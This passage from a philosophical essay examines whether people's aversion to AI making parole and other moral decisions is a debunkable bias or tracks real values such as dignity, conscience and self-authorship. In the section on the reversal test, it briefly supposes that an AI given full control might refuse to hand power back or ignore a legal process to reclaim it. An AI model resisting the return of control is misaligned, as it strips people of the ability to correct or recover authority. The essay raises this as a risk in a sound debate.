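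Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, drew on Greene's earlier work to question whether moral intuitions should have any authority. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but wouldn't push a large stranger off a footbridge to stop it, even though the numbers are the same. Greene scanned people's brains while they judged such cases and found more activity in areas associated with emotion when the harm was close and personal. People who approved of causing such harm to save more lives took longer to answer than people who didn't, which suggests they had to overcome an emotional reaction.

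Singer explains this by noting that for most of human history, people could only attack one another at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Humans therefore evolved a strong reaction to that kind of violence, but not to throwing a switch. He sees no moral importance in whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago, and so no reason to look for a principle that justifies the reaction. He adds that brain scans alone can't establish this. The argument also depends on the moral premise that closeness doesn't matter.

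The argument is hard to apply to AI because Singer's explanation would predict too little feeling about machines rather than too much. A computer that refuses parole is more like the switch than the push, since it harms people at a distance and in a way our ancestors never encountered. If our instincts don't respond to such harm, people may be less troubled by automated decisions than they ought to be. To debunk the aversion, someone would have to identify an instinct that overreacts to machines. For example, people may have evolved to want to see the face of anyone with power over them, but nobody has shown that this is why they object to an AI parole board.

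Laakasuo, Herzon and colleagues (2021), in *Socio-cognitive biases in folk AI ethics and risk discourse*, suggest a different mismatch, between AI and the categories into which people automatically sort what they meet. These categories include agents, which have thoughts and feelings, and tools, which don't. AI acts like an agent but is made like a tool, and humans evolved no category for such a thing. People therefore wince when someone kicks a robot dog, or assume that a learning system must be predictable because it only does what its programmers told it to. An AI that judges people without being a person might well seem disturbing for the same reason.

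But the biases that Laakasuo and colleagues describe can also make people trust machines too much, because people often see algorithms as coolly rational. In 2017, software chose which passengers had to leave an overbooked United Airlines flight. No staff member questioned the choice, and one passenger suffered a concussion and lost a tooth when he was forcibly removed. Laakasuo and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid company hierarchy could have had the same effect without software. But if they are right that staff trusted the software too much, evolution has made both trust in AI and aversion to it unreliable, so there is no reason to discount only the aversion.

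It is also unclear how unfamiliar the problem is. The machine is new, but people have always had to decide whether to trust someone who has done wrong, and who should make that decision. Greene's definition also includes personal experience, and a prisoner who has lost a hearing because of a risk score has a lot of personal experience with the problem. Not everyone agrees that emotional intuitions are suspect. *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* cites Woodward and Allman's 2007 defence of them as harmless short-cuts, which would mean they quickly reach conclusions that slower thinking might support.

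### Holding a group together

The economist Robin Hanson has a theory of the sacred that could debunk the feeling without appealing to the Stone Age. *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same* (Hanson, 2023) lists 68 features that tend to go with treating something as sacred and explains most of them with two hypotheses. The first, from the sociologist Émile Durkheim, is that seeing something as sacred together binds a group. The second draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about distant things than about near ones. A sick woman sees her treatment in detail while her healthy neighbours see it only vaguely, so they may disagree about it. If they all view medicine as if from a distance, they can agree.

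A debunking argument based on this theory would be:

1. Groups treat things as sacred because sharing that view holds them together.
2. A shared view can hold a group together whether or not it is correct.
3. So a group's sense that human judgment is sacred is no evidence that humans should keep making the decisions.

The conclusion follows only if group bonding is the whole explanation. Treating children's lives as sacred may bring parents closer together, but they presumably chose children's lives because children matter. Nobody has shown that opposition to AI authority binds people together. In his talk *Deflecting The Sacred*, Hanson says that democracy, family and religion are hard to change because they are sacred, and all three had communities around them long before AI existed. If the theory applies to parole, the sacred thing is probably something older than AI, such as the right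 to a hearing before other people.

Hanson's second hypothesis is more useful here because it suggests what kind of mistake people make. If they see sacred things from afar, they will tend to idealize them and overlook the details. Someone who holds the parole hearing sacred may picture a wise board listening carefully to a prisoner. In Louisiana, one no vote can now block parole, and some board members used to refuse anyone whose risk score wasn't low. An objector who compares the machine with an imaginary board is making the wrong comparison. She might still object if she compared it with a real one, but she would have to look closely at a real hearing to find out.

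### Objecting without reasons

Other critics focus on whether people can defend the feeling rather than on its history. In a study from 2000, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once. They use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. When they mentioned harms such as birth defects, an interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many dropped their reasons but still thought it was wrong, and admitted they couldn't explain why. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding.

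Inzlicht sees something similar in critics of AI. He described a colleague who won't use AI because it wastes water. Given evidence that it doesn't, the colleague complains that AI makes things up, and when that complaint fails too, says that the struggle of doing the work was the point all along. Inzlicht thinks such people are rationalizing a gut feeling. If so, one could argue as follows:

1. Some people go on objecting to AI authority after someone has answered every reason they give.
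2. People who do this have a feeling but no reason.
3. A feeling without a reason deserves no weight in decisions about AI.
4. So we should give their objection no weight.

The first premise is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by running Haidt's interview on AI authority. The second is doubtful even for Julie and Mark. Royzman and two colleagues replied to Haidt in 2015 that many people don't believe the story and think that siblings who sleep together risk harming themselves or their family. These people have a reason, which the interviewer has dismissed without answering. Once Royzman and his colleagues allowed for this, they found very few people who were truly dumbfounded.

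Someone who objects to an AI parole board has even better grounds for disbelief. An interviewer may assure her that the system is accurate and unbiased, but officials and companies have said the same about systems that were neither. If she doubts the assurance, she isn't dumbfounded. Inzlicht's colleague isn't clearly dumbfounded either, because the value of doing the work oneself is a reason, and facts about water or accuracy don't refute it. Perhaps the colleague raised the other complaints first because they sounded more respectable.

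The third premise is too strong as well. Native speakers can hear that a sentence is ungrammatical without being able to state the rule it breaks, and they are usually right. Similarly, a feeling may have a reason that nobody has worked out yet. Dumbfounding is still a good reason for an objector to be less confident, particularly if other people don't share her feeling and can explain why.

### The reversal test on parole

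People may also object to AI authority because they are used to human authority. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) proposed a way to detect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the status quo. Part of their evidence is a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some of the customers already had much more reliable service than others. In the group with reliable service, 60.2 percent chose to keep it and only 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the group with unreliable service, 58.3 percent chose to keep it and only 5.8 percent chose the more reliable service. The two groups probably did not both happen to have the service that suited them.

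Bostrom and Ord were mainly interested in human intelligence. Many people think it would be bad to make everyone more intelligent, even by safe means, but hardly anyone wants to make people less intelligent. Together, these views imply that the present level is better than any level close to it. That would be a remarkable coincidence, so anyone who believes it owes an explanation. If they can't give one, they are probably biased towards the status quo.

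To apply the test to parole, suppose an AI gives the parole board an estimate, and a member opposes giving the AI more authority. Would she want it to have less, so that the board decided without the estimate?

If she says yes, she passes the reversal test. Bostrom and Ord say much the same of the philosopher Michael Sandel, who opposes the genetic enhancement of children and also seems to think that parents already influence their children too much. Someone with a taboo on machine judgment may well say yes, since even using a machine's estimate gives the machine a part in the decision. The test is therefore least effective against the most absolute objectors and more effective against moderates who are happy with things as they are.

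If the member says no, she has to explain why the present arrangement is best. The cost of changing the law and retraining staff is a weak reason, because a state pays it once, while better decisions would help people for years. Risk is a better reason, because an AI with more authority might repeat one mistake in thousands of cases. But human boards repeat their mistakes too, and the strength of this reason depends on how the possible losses compare with the possible gains. She can't plausibly say that long experience has shown the present balance to be right, because within six years Louisiana went from using its score in parole decisions to making a low score a requirement.

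Opponents of giving an AI more authority have a better answer to the test if the AI already makes recommendations. The test works best for things that vary smoothly, such as intelligence or electricity prices, where the current level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. Authority changes in steps, and when an AI moves from recommending to deciding, a prisoner can stay in prison without any human having chosen to keep him there. Someone who thinks a person should have to make that choice has a principled reason to let the AI recommend but not decide, and would stop there whether she started with more AI involvement or less. Most people in Bigman and Gray's study of the injured boy chose this arrangement, with the computer advising and the doctor deciding. That looks more like an attempt to get the benefit of both than an attachment to the status quo.

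The test can also count against machine authority. In Louisiana, the risk score alone now determines the outcome for prisoners who score moderate or high. A legislator who opposes both returning those cases to the board and automatically releasing prisoners with low scores has to explain why the present mixture is right. If AI authority spreads, status quo bias will increasingly favor keeping it.

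Bentham's Bulldog uses a similar reversal to answer the worry that a handover to AI would be irreversible. Leaving power with humans can be irreversible too, since people have sometimes locked in harmful institutions for very long periods. This is a fair point, but the risks aren't equal, because humans who keep power can still hand it over later, while an AI with full control might be able to refuse to give it back. Bentham's Bulldog recommends a legal process to reclaim power if the handover comes early, but that process would work only if the AI respected it.

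Bostrom and Ord also devised a double reversal test, which is meant to account for costs and risks automatically. In their example, poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy can exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than before. Nobody would add new poison to prevent this. It therefore seems that the therapy would have been a good idea even without the original poison.

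A parole version of the double reversal test might start with a surge in cases that leaves the board only minutes for each prisoner. To keep the board's decisions from getting worse, the state lets an AI decide, subject to human veto. A few years later the surge ends. Should the state take the AI's new authority away? If not, there is a strong case that the AI should have had it from the start. But many people would say yes, and they wouldn't sound absurd the way someone would who wanted to poison the water to stop people becoming smarter. They could see the AI's authority as an emergency measure and human judgment as worth restoring. The test works for intelligence because nobody values being less intelligent. It can't settle a dispute about whether human judgment has value beyond its results. Bostrom and Ord apply their tests only to consequences and leave room for other moral constraints.

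### Aversions that faded

People who want to discount the feeling often point out that earlier generations felt the same about things we now accept. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer studied one of the best examples, life insurance. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans thought it sacrilegious to put a price on a death, and few bought policies. By the end of the century, buying one had become a responsible father's duty. In vitro fertilization (IVF) had a similar history. Its early critics included Leon Kass, who later became the best-known defender of repugnance as a moral guide. Millions of children have been born through IVF since the first in 1978, and most people in rich countries now see it as ordinary medicine.

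These cases suggest an argument from experience. Feelings of violation about new practices have often turned out to be mistaken. The feeling about AI authority resembles them, so it is probably mistaken too.

People choose these examples because the aversions faded, so the examples don't show how often aversions fade. Suppose that 100 new practices had provoked such feelings, and that people came to accept 20 of them and went on condemning the other 80. A writer could fill a book with the 20 and leave the impression that these feelings are nearly always wrong. People don't think of the taboos that lasted as aversions to new things, because they now see them simply as morality. A fair test would start with aversions recorded when the practices were new and follow all of them, but that is much harder than recalling the famous failures.

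The fact that an aversion faded also doesn't show that it was mistaken. People may drop an aversion because they have learned something, or only because they have grown used to what they once disliked. Some opponents of IVF feared that it would produce damaged babies, and the birth of healthy babies was good evidence against this. That fear was an ordinary objection rather than a taboo. The Catholic Church still opposes IVF, and its objections don't depend on the babies' health.

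Life insurance is a better example of a taboo, but people came to accept it because the companies and their supporters persuaded them to see a policy as a man's act of devotion, protecting his family after his death, rather than as a price on his life. Tetlock described this kind of recasting of taboo trade-offs. AI parole could become acceptable in the same way if people came to see it as a duty to future victims. But showing that people's feelings can be changed this way doesn't establish whether they should be.

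### When moralizing is justified

Inzlicht and Oldemburgo de Mello draw different lessons from their joint research on the moralization of AI. They discussed the matter with readers of *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026). When a reader asked whether it is ever right to moralize, Inzlicht replied that he had come to think people should do it as little as possible, and that when they do, their judgments should respond to evidence about consequences. He accepts that some absolute rules are necessary, but worries that they leave people with no way to correct a majority that considers homosexuality an abomination.

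This is a serious worry about treating a feeling as beyond question. But people can challenge an absolute rule without measuring consequences. They can ask whether it is consistent with other rules, or whether it denies some people a right that everyone else has. Opponents of laws against homosexuality made both arguments. If people had to give up a rule whenever the evidence favoured breaking it, they would have to give up the rule against torture as soon as someone showed that torture worked.

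Oldemburgo de Mello wants to draw people who moralize about AI into research and regulation, without asking them to stop moralizing. This is partly because AI companies have money and lobbyists, while their critics have little power. She compares these critics to people with extreme political views, some of whom know the most about politics and are more likely to correct the other side's misinformation. She thinks the critics should get their facts right, since companies and policymakers can easily dismiss inaccurate complaints. In her second essay, she grants that someone could reasonably oppose AI absolutely, but asks whether the facts about AI and the psychology of moralization support doing so.

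Her approach treats the feeling as a reason to investigate rather than as a conclusion. It suits people whose moral concern rests on claims about the world, such as whether a parole system is biased. It offers less to someone who would object whatever the research found, because they could correct everyone else's factual errors in the discussion and still have no reason to change their mind.

### Debunking the case for deference

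Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a belief has lost some of its support, not that it is false. A prisoner judged dangerous because he looks like a film villain may really be dangerous. If the feeling against AI authority turned out to be a leftover instinct or a way to signal group membership, it would stop counting as evidence, but objections about accountability, accuracy and what machines lack would be just as strong. Showing that the AI should decide would still require a positive argument for deferring to it.

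That argument also relies on intuitions, and their origins may be equally doubtful. Singer anticipates the objection that his preference for saving five people over one is itself an intuition, and replies that it differs from the intuitions Haidt and Greene study. This is plausible for five and one, but Bentham's Bulldog relies on intuitions about far stranger things, such as the value of filling distant galaxies with happy digital minds. Nobody has evolutionary, cultural or personal experience of that, so by Greene's definition it is about as unfamiliar as a problem can be. Unfamiliarity is therefore at least as good a reason to distrust a feeling about galaxies as to distrust one about parole. Greene would recommend careful reasoning in both cases, but reasoning has to start from some view of what matters. As Cosmos Institute points out, people who have almost no idea what the best futures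 look like also can't be sure that an AI should maximize expected value.

The other debunking arguments apply just as easily to people who admire AI. They form communities too, and they may idealize a future AI judge as much as others idealize the parole board. Some may trust an AI's judgment because it seems coolly rational, as the airline's staff perhaps did. They might also struggle to explain why only results should matter, yet still believe it.

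Experience can correct some beliefs about AI authority. A state could test whether an AI predicts reoffending better than a parole board by recording both sets of predictions and tracking whether the prisoners it releases reoffend. The record would expose a system that was much worse than its makers claimed, though it wouldn't show what the prisoners who were kept in would have done. No such record could test the belief that only results matter or that a prisoner is owed a human judge.

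## The view that the feeling recognises something of value

Some philosophers and religious thinkers hold that people who recoil from an AI parole board have noticed a real wrong, even if they can't describe it. This belief could be true even if no record could test it. In the strongest form of the view, the feeling gives us a reason to suspect that something valuable is at stake, and we then work out what it is by thinking carefully. Candidates include human wisdom, conscience, running one's own life, the dignity of the person judged, and an understanding of moral reasons. The answer matters because these values rule out different levels of AI authority, and a better machine would satisfy some of them.

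### Repugnance as evidence

When scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, many people found the idea of cloning humans revolting but couldn't explain why. The bioethicist Leon Kass defended this reaction in a magazine article, which he expanded the following year. Kass (1998) argues in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* that nobody can give reasons that fully match the horror of father-daughter incest or of eating human flesh, yet we don't conclude that the horror is baseless.

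Kass claims that widespread revulsion is prima facie evidence of a violation, which stands until someone rebuts it, though he concedes that revulsion is not an argument. The whole burden of argument then falls on anyone who calls the revulsion timidity or superstition. On this view, a state that wanted to give an AI the final decision on parole would have to show that people's horror was misplaced, even if they offered no justification for it.

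Kass's argument depends on the feeling being widespread. In the surveys by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, only a minority opposed any given use of AI, so the argument gives little support to a general objection to AI. It gives more support to an objection to AI having final authority over punishment, since Eriksson and colleagues' participants firmly rejected AI sentencing without human review. They were neutral about using AI to predict crimes, so the argument hardly counts against AI that makes forecasts.

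The philosopher Martha Nussbaum thinks Kass picked examples that suit his argument. In *Disgust and Our Animal Bodies*, a chapter of her book on disgust, shame and the law, Nussbaum (2004) points out that his list of horrors also includes rape and murder, and that nearly everything on it harms someone who hasn't consented. We can explain why murder is wrong without appealing to disgust. Only the treatment of corpses seems to involve no such harm, and she would rather argue about that case than trust a feeling.

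She then puts a dilemma to Kass. Many people have felt disgust at Jews, at mixed-race couples and at disabled people who appear in public. If he says that disgust was a good guide in all these cases, he is defending something monstrous. If he says it was sometimes a bad guide, he needs a way to tell wise repugnance from unwise repugnance, and he doesn't offer one.

Nussbaum is a little unfair when she writes that Kass wants a ban without further argument. He thinks people can put part of the wisdom of their horror into words, and he spends much of the article doing so. He argues that cloning would confuse a child's identity, turn children into products and give their makers a kind of despotism over them. But once he has stated these reasons, they can be judged without the repugnance that prompted them. Even if repugnance is often a response to something harmless, it still gives people a reason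 to check for harm, but it doesn't entitle them to make others prove there is none.

It is also hard to see what could count against a feeling on Kass's account. He admits that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, but adds "not always for the better". He could therefore treat lasting horror at AI judges as a warning and still attribute its disappearance to cultural decay.

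Kass considers a version of the reversal test. A friend asked him to imagine that humans had always reproduced asexually and that someone had just invented sex. Would he then have to defend asexual reproduction as natural and profound? He answers that human life could never have existed without sex. That answer doesn't work for parole boards, because people would still have been people if machines had always decided who left prison. Some of them might have been horrified by the idea of letting tired and prejudiced neighbours decide instead.

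Nussbaum's history is a weaker objection to the feeling about AI than to Kass's general theory. On her account, disgust is a fear of contamination, which people project onto vulnerable groups because they are uncomfortable with their own animal bodies. In research she cites by Paul Rozin, who also worked on the studies of modified food, people refused to eat a sterilized cockroach although it couldn't hurt them, which looks a lot like consequence insensitivity. But nobody has shown that people feel contaminated by an AI judge, and they may instead be angry, as the absolutists about dolphin fishing were. An aversion to a machine also doesn't degrade any group of people, although it might harm prisoners whom a better system would have released.

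Nussbaum argues that indignation, or anger at a wrongful harm, has a proper place in the law because people can state their reasons for it publicly and others can examine those reasons. By her standard, someone who objects to an AI parole board has to say whom it wrongs and how.

The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, adopted a more cautious form of Kass's idea when it set up a Council on AI Ethics in 2026. In *Offloading Ourselves*, the council's founding document, Boyd explains that the members treat gut reactions as starting points that "may provoke more than they prove". For example, Boyd asks what exactly is disturbing about Calvin Alexander's cancelled hearing in Louisiana. It may be that Alexander deserved parole, that nothing he did after his crime could help him, or that no person made the decision. A more accurate score that took account of his conduct in prison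 would fix the first two problems but not the third. If the case would still disturb us, the absence of a person must matter in itself.

### Tasks that demand wisdom

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came to believe this about judges and therapists fifty years ago. In the 1960s he had created ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning people's statements into questions. He was alarmed that people responded as if it understood them. According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, some of his colleagues foresaw cheap automated therapy for everyone, and the astronomer Carl Sagan believed in it too.

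In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgments, and that some of these might be correct. But in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, he objected that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He compared such decisions to very sophisticated coin tosses. If a judge tossed a coin and happened to free an innocent man, she would still have decided his case in an unacceptable way.

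The comparison is unfair to an accurate parole system, which, unlike a coin, isn't right only by luck. Weizenbaum's deeper reason was that human judgment grows out of a human life, with a body, a childhood and ties to other people, so he thought any other intelligence, however great, would remain alien to human concerns. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he distinguished deciding, which a computer could be programmed to do, from choosing, which takes judgment and draws on emotions as well as calculation. In these terms, a computer could decide that a prisoner's risk of reoffending falls below some limit, but someone would still have to choose the limit and choose whether applying one is the right way to treat that prisoner.

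Weizenbaum proposed two different prohibitions. He wrote that because nobody yet knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This is an ordinary objection to what machines lack, and it would lapse if someone built a wise machine. But he also held that some acts of thought "ought to be attempted only by humans", however intelligent machines become (quoted in Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine*, 2025).

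The permanent ban needs more support than Weizenbaum gave it. Judges often decide the fate of people whose lives are alien to them, and we ask them to listen and use their imagination, not to have been poor or addicted themselves. Modern AI systems have also learned from an enormous amount of human writing about poverty and addiction, which he could hardly have foreseen. He might answer that reading about shame is different from having felt it. That is a fair point, but it may only be a reason to doubt that the machine is wise, which would support the temporary ban. To defend a permanent one, he would have to claim that we owe a prisoner a judge who has felt shame, even if a judge who hasn't would decide better.

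Weizenbaum's reaction also had one mark of a taboo. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Weizenbaum called even asking this question "a monstrous obscenity", much as people were outraged at the hospital director merely for thinking about money. But Weizenbaum also gave reasons.

Both prohibitions apply even where the computer would not have final authority. A system that recommends releasing a prisoner has to weigh remorse against risk, which takes wisdom, while estimating the chance of another crime takes only calculation. A therapist usually has no authority over her patients, so the worry in her case is presumably about a false relationship, or about what happens to people who come to see themselves as something a program can treat. *The Limits of Computation*, another article about Weizenbaum, quotes his view that computers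 had amplified existing pressures towards a "mechanistic image" of man.

### Conscience and the image of God

Pope Leo XIV has made AI a central concern of the Catholic Church. Shortly after his election in 2025, he told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. On 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of Leo XIII's letter on capital and labour, he signed an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. The Vatican released it ten days later as *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). Its stated subject is "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence".

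The Church had already taken a position on delegating decisions to machines. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, set out much of it in a speech to G7 leaders in June 2024. Two Vatican departments developed it in January 2025 in *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence.

Francis discussed an example similar to Louisiana's, in which programs help judges decide whether to move a prisoner to home confinement by predicting whether he will reoffend. He warned that this can amount to letting a machine make the final decision about a person's future. The data may contain prejudices, he said, and a machine cannot take into account that human beings are always developing and can surprise us. He wanted people to keep proper control over the choices that AI programs make, because "human dignity itself depends on it".

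Francis also drew nearly the same distinction as Weizenbaum, but with the words swapped. He held that a machine can choose among options using fixed criteria or statistics, but only a person can decide, and does so in the heart. *Antiqua et Nova* connects this with conscience. According to the note, only a human being is a moral agent, who acts freely, answers for the consequences, and can listen to a conscience that calls people to do good and avoid evil.

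Much of this requires no belief in God. An atheist can worry about prejudiced data, want someone to answer for the decision, and think that the prisoner may have changed. A better machine could meet some of these concerns, since its makers could remove prejudices from the data and include recent conduct. Human boards also rely on a prisoner's past, and they don't always consider that the prisoner may have changed.

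Two of the Church's claims need theological premises. *Antiqua et Nova* grounds human dignity in the belief that God created people in his own image, so their worth doesn't depend on any skill that a machine might match. It also describes conscience as bearing witness to a truth that comes from God, which no engineer could build into a machine. Anyone who accepts these premises can hold that moral decisions belong to people however good machines become, while others can ask what a conscience does and whether a machine that did the same things would have one.

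Nussbaum objects to Kass that, in a state whose citizens hold different beliefs, an argument from divine purposes carries no weight until someone translates it into terms that could persuade people outside the faith. A Catholic board member could refuse on religious grounds to defer to an AI, but Louisiana would need other grounds to require every board to refuse.

Francis's position most clearly rules out an AI that makes final decisions. It also rules out an AI whose decisions humans can veto but hardly ever do, because its decisions are then final in practice. It allows an AI that informs or recommends. On weapons, Francis went further and said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

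### Writing one's own life

Secular writers also argue that human choice has value beyond its results. The Cosmos Institute makes this argument in reply to the four arguments for AI deference. It holds that a good life is a practice of "self-authorship" rather than a set of outcomes, and that the freedom to choose badly is part of what makes a choice worth having. In its view, people develop judgment by making choices, getting some of them wrong and living with the results, so someone who received perfect decisions from a machine would remain undeveloped.

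The institute adds that people's loyalties and projects make them who they are. A system that steered everyone towards the best overall outcome would treat these commitments as quantities to weigh against everything else, and would damage some of them. If a man visits his sick mother only because an app has calculated that he should, he has done what a good son does, but she might reasonably feel that something is missing.

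According to the institute, no gains elsewhere can compensate for a loss of autonomy. This makes autonomy a sacred value in the sense Tetlock and colleagues described, though the institute gives an argument for it. There is better support in that argument for the claim that authorship matters than for the claim that it outweighs everything else. For example, someone who would die without a treatment that only an AI could choose would gain little from making the choice themselves and getting it wrong.

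This argument becomes more pressing as machines improve, because a superb adviser tempts people to stop making the decisions they would still practise making with an unreliable one. Boyd sees the danger in habit, because each time someone asks an AI for an answer, the benefit looks far greater than the harm. He cites research by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, on 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers found a potential for "severe disempowerment", in which the AI's influence fundamentally compromises a person's own judgment, in about one in every few thousand conversations, and cases they considered mild in about 1 in 60. These rates are low, but most chatbots have no formal authority over their users, so limiting an AI to recommendations is not enough to protect self-authorship.

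AI can also give people more control over their lives. Boyd describes Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student at the University of Notre Dame. Delivery robots free her from depending on other people for every meal, ChatGPT makes mathematics practice problems that her screen reader can handle, and an app describes what is in front of her phone. She uses all of these as tools for ends she chooses herself. Even someone who defers to an AI can remain in charge of her life. If she lets it manage her pension so that she can spend her evenings playing the cello, she may direct more of her life than she did before.

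In private life, then, self-authorship rules out letting an AI make the final decision about most of what matters to a person, and it counts against habitually following its recommendations. A person can still defer to an AI on any single question.

The argument is much weaker when the decision affects someone else. Serving on a parole board may well improve a member's judgment of character, but that is no reason to keep a harmless man in prison. The prisoner doesn't decide his own case under either a human board or a machine, but he needs to be able to influence the decision. Boyd recounts that Alexander said officials had told him he could do nothing to change his score. A system that gave prisoners credit for what they did in prison would answer this complaint even if it had the final say.

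### A judge who can feel the weight of the decision

Perhaps we owe the prisoner a particular kind of judge. Boyd quotes the philosopher John Tasioulas, who speaks of "a human right to a human decision". One way to defend such a right is as follows:

1. Keeping a person in prison does him grave harm, even when it is justified.
2. Whoever does this to him ought to recognise what they are doing.
3. Full recognition includes feeling the weight of the harm as well as knowing about it.
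4. A machine feels nothing.
5. So a machine ought not to decide to keep a person in prison.

On this view, we treat a person with respect partly by finding it hard to harm him, as a doctor does when he finds it hard to give a patient bad news. The view doesn't claim that feeling makes judges more accurate, so a sufficiently accurate machine wouldn't refute it. It fits the finding that people thought a human officer with little capacity for emotion was less suited to ordering a drone strike.

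The third premise is the most doubtful. The Louisiana board members who refused everyone above a certain risk score probably did not feel the weight of each refusal. An experienced judge may feel very little by her thousandth case and still be fair and careful. If prisoners have a right to a judge who feels the weight, the present system violates it constantly. A defender can reply that a prisoner can reproach a callous judge for failing at something she could have done, whereas nobody can sensibly reproach a machine for callousness. But that shifts the argument from feeling to responsibility.

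The fourth premise might stop being true if someone built a machine that could feel, and this argument would then no longer count against letting it judge. In 2019 the legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson offered a different argument that would still apply, which is that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A juror knows that she could one day be the defendant, and this puts her on the same footing as the person in front of her. A machine will never stand trial or come up for parole, however intelligent or sensitive it is. One weakness of this argument is that many judges have little chance of going to prison, so the equality may be rather theoretical.

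Concern for dignity may also lie behind objections that sound more technical. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord argue in *The Technology of Outrage* (2024) that heated disputes about whether algorithms can be biased mask deeper concerns about personhood and dehumanization. They don't test this claim on the people who are outraged. If they are right, removing the bias from a risk score would not satisfy many of its critics, because they also object to treating a person as a set of statistics.

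Unlike a taboo on machine judges, a right to a human judge is something the prisoner can presumably give up, if the right is his, as defendants give up the right to a jury. Suppose an AI would release Alexander, but a board that requires only one no vote to refuse release would turn him down. It would be strange to keep him in prison out of respect for his dignity. Someone with a taboo would object to a machine releasing him even if he had begged for it.

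The argument also applies mainly to refusals, since nobody needs to feel the weight of a decision to release someone. It therefore rules out letting an AI make the final decision to refuse parole, or issue refusals that take effect unless a human steps in, but it allows automatic releases. By this standard, Louisiana has its rules the wrong way round, because a score alone can deny a prisoner a hearing but only people can release him.

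An AI that recommends refusal would be acceptable only if the human who follows its recommendation has really considered the case. Boyd describes Maven, an American system that helps the military choose targets. A person approves every strike, but news reports suggest that the operators get far too little time to check the information, so their approval is in effect a formality. A board member with thirty seconds for each file would be in much the same position. Her signature would officially make the decision a human one, but the prisoner would get nothing that he deserves according to the argument.

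### Taking moral advice on trust

Suppose the AI only recommends and the board members have plenty of time. They follow its recommendation and accept that release is right because they trust the AI, without understanding the reasons. Adopting a moral judgment this way is called moral deference, and philosophers were debating it well before chatbots could give advice.

Hardly anyone objects to deferring to a reliable system about facts. A board member can believe a forecast of reoffending because such a system produced it. But suppose she also believes that mercy should outweigh the risk in this case, and when the victim's sister asks why, she can say only that this was the system's output. Most people would feel that something had gone wrong, even if the system was right.

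In a 2011 article on moral expertise, Sarah McGrath treated this reaction as a puzzle for moral realists, who think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If there are such facts, some people presumably know more of them than others, and deferring to those people should be as sensible as deferring to a doctor. Deferring to them may seem odd because we can't check moral experts independently. If a forecaster predicts rain and it stays dry, everyone can see that she was wrong. But to check a moral expert's record, we would have to use the moral judgment we were thinking of replacing.

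On this explanation, moral deference may be acceptable in principle, but it is hard to know whom to trust. That difficulty counts against deferring to an AI about how much remorse should matter, whether the AI only makes recommendations or has more authority, but not against deferring to it about who will reoffend, because the state can check those predictions. A better AI would help only if people could tell that it was better.

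In a 2009 article on moral testimony, Alison Hills instead located the problem in a lack of moral understanding. She described Eleanor, who enjoys meat but realises that eating it raises moral questions. Rather than think them through, Eleanor asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills allowed that Eleanor may know that it is wrong, but argued that she lacks moral understanding, which is a set of abilities. Someone who understands why eating meat is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words and work out what the same reasons imply in a similar case, whereas Eleanor couldn't say whether her friend's view covers oysters.

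Hills thinks understanding matters because a good person does the right thing for the right reasons and can justify herself to others. Even a perfect adviser can't give someone this merely by telling her what to do, so the argument holds however accurate the AI becomes. But it is compatible with an AI that recommends, as long as its users treat the recommendation as a way of learning to see the reasons for themselves. If the AI explained its reasons and the board member came to grasp them, she would understand the decision and would no longer need to defer. If the AI made the final decision, none of the humans involved would need to understand it, even if the AI did.

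David Enoch replied in 2014, in *A Defense of Moral Deference*, that seeking one's own moral understanding can put too much risk on other people. He imagined having to decide whether to support a war when he knew that a friend's moral judgment about wars was more reliable than his own. If he relies on his own judgment instead of his friend's, he is more likely to take part in a grave wrong, and he exposes strangers to that risk for the sake of making up his own mind. Enoch agrees that there is something regrettable about a person who needs to defer, but he thinks that she should defer anyway.

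Suppose the figures used earlier for forecasts applied to moral verdicts, so that a board member was right in 65 cases out of 100 and an AI in 80. If she refused to defer, she would make 15 more mistakes in every 100 cases. Each mistake would wrong a prisoner who deserved release or endanger someone else, and it would be hard to justify this to the people affected by saying that she was developing her moral understanding.

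But she would need some way to know that the AI was right in 80 cases. Enoch's friend can earn trust over time if Enoch keeps coming to agree with him after reflection. A board could keep a similar record by noting every disagreement with the AI and asking its members to reconsider the case a year later. If they usually came to think that the AI had been right, they would have some evidence that it judged better. But members who had worked with the AI for a year might have absorbed its views, and would then agree with it more often whether or not it was right. The Cosmos Institute makes a similar point about systems that shape the preferences they claim to satisfy. The board would get better evidence from people who had never seen the AI's recommendations.

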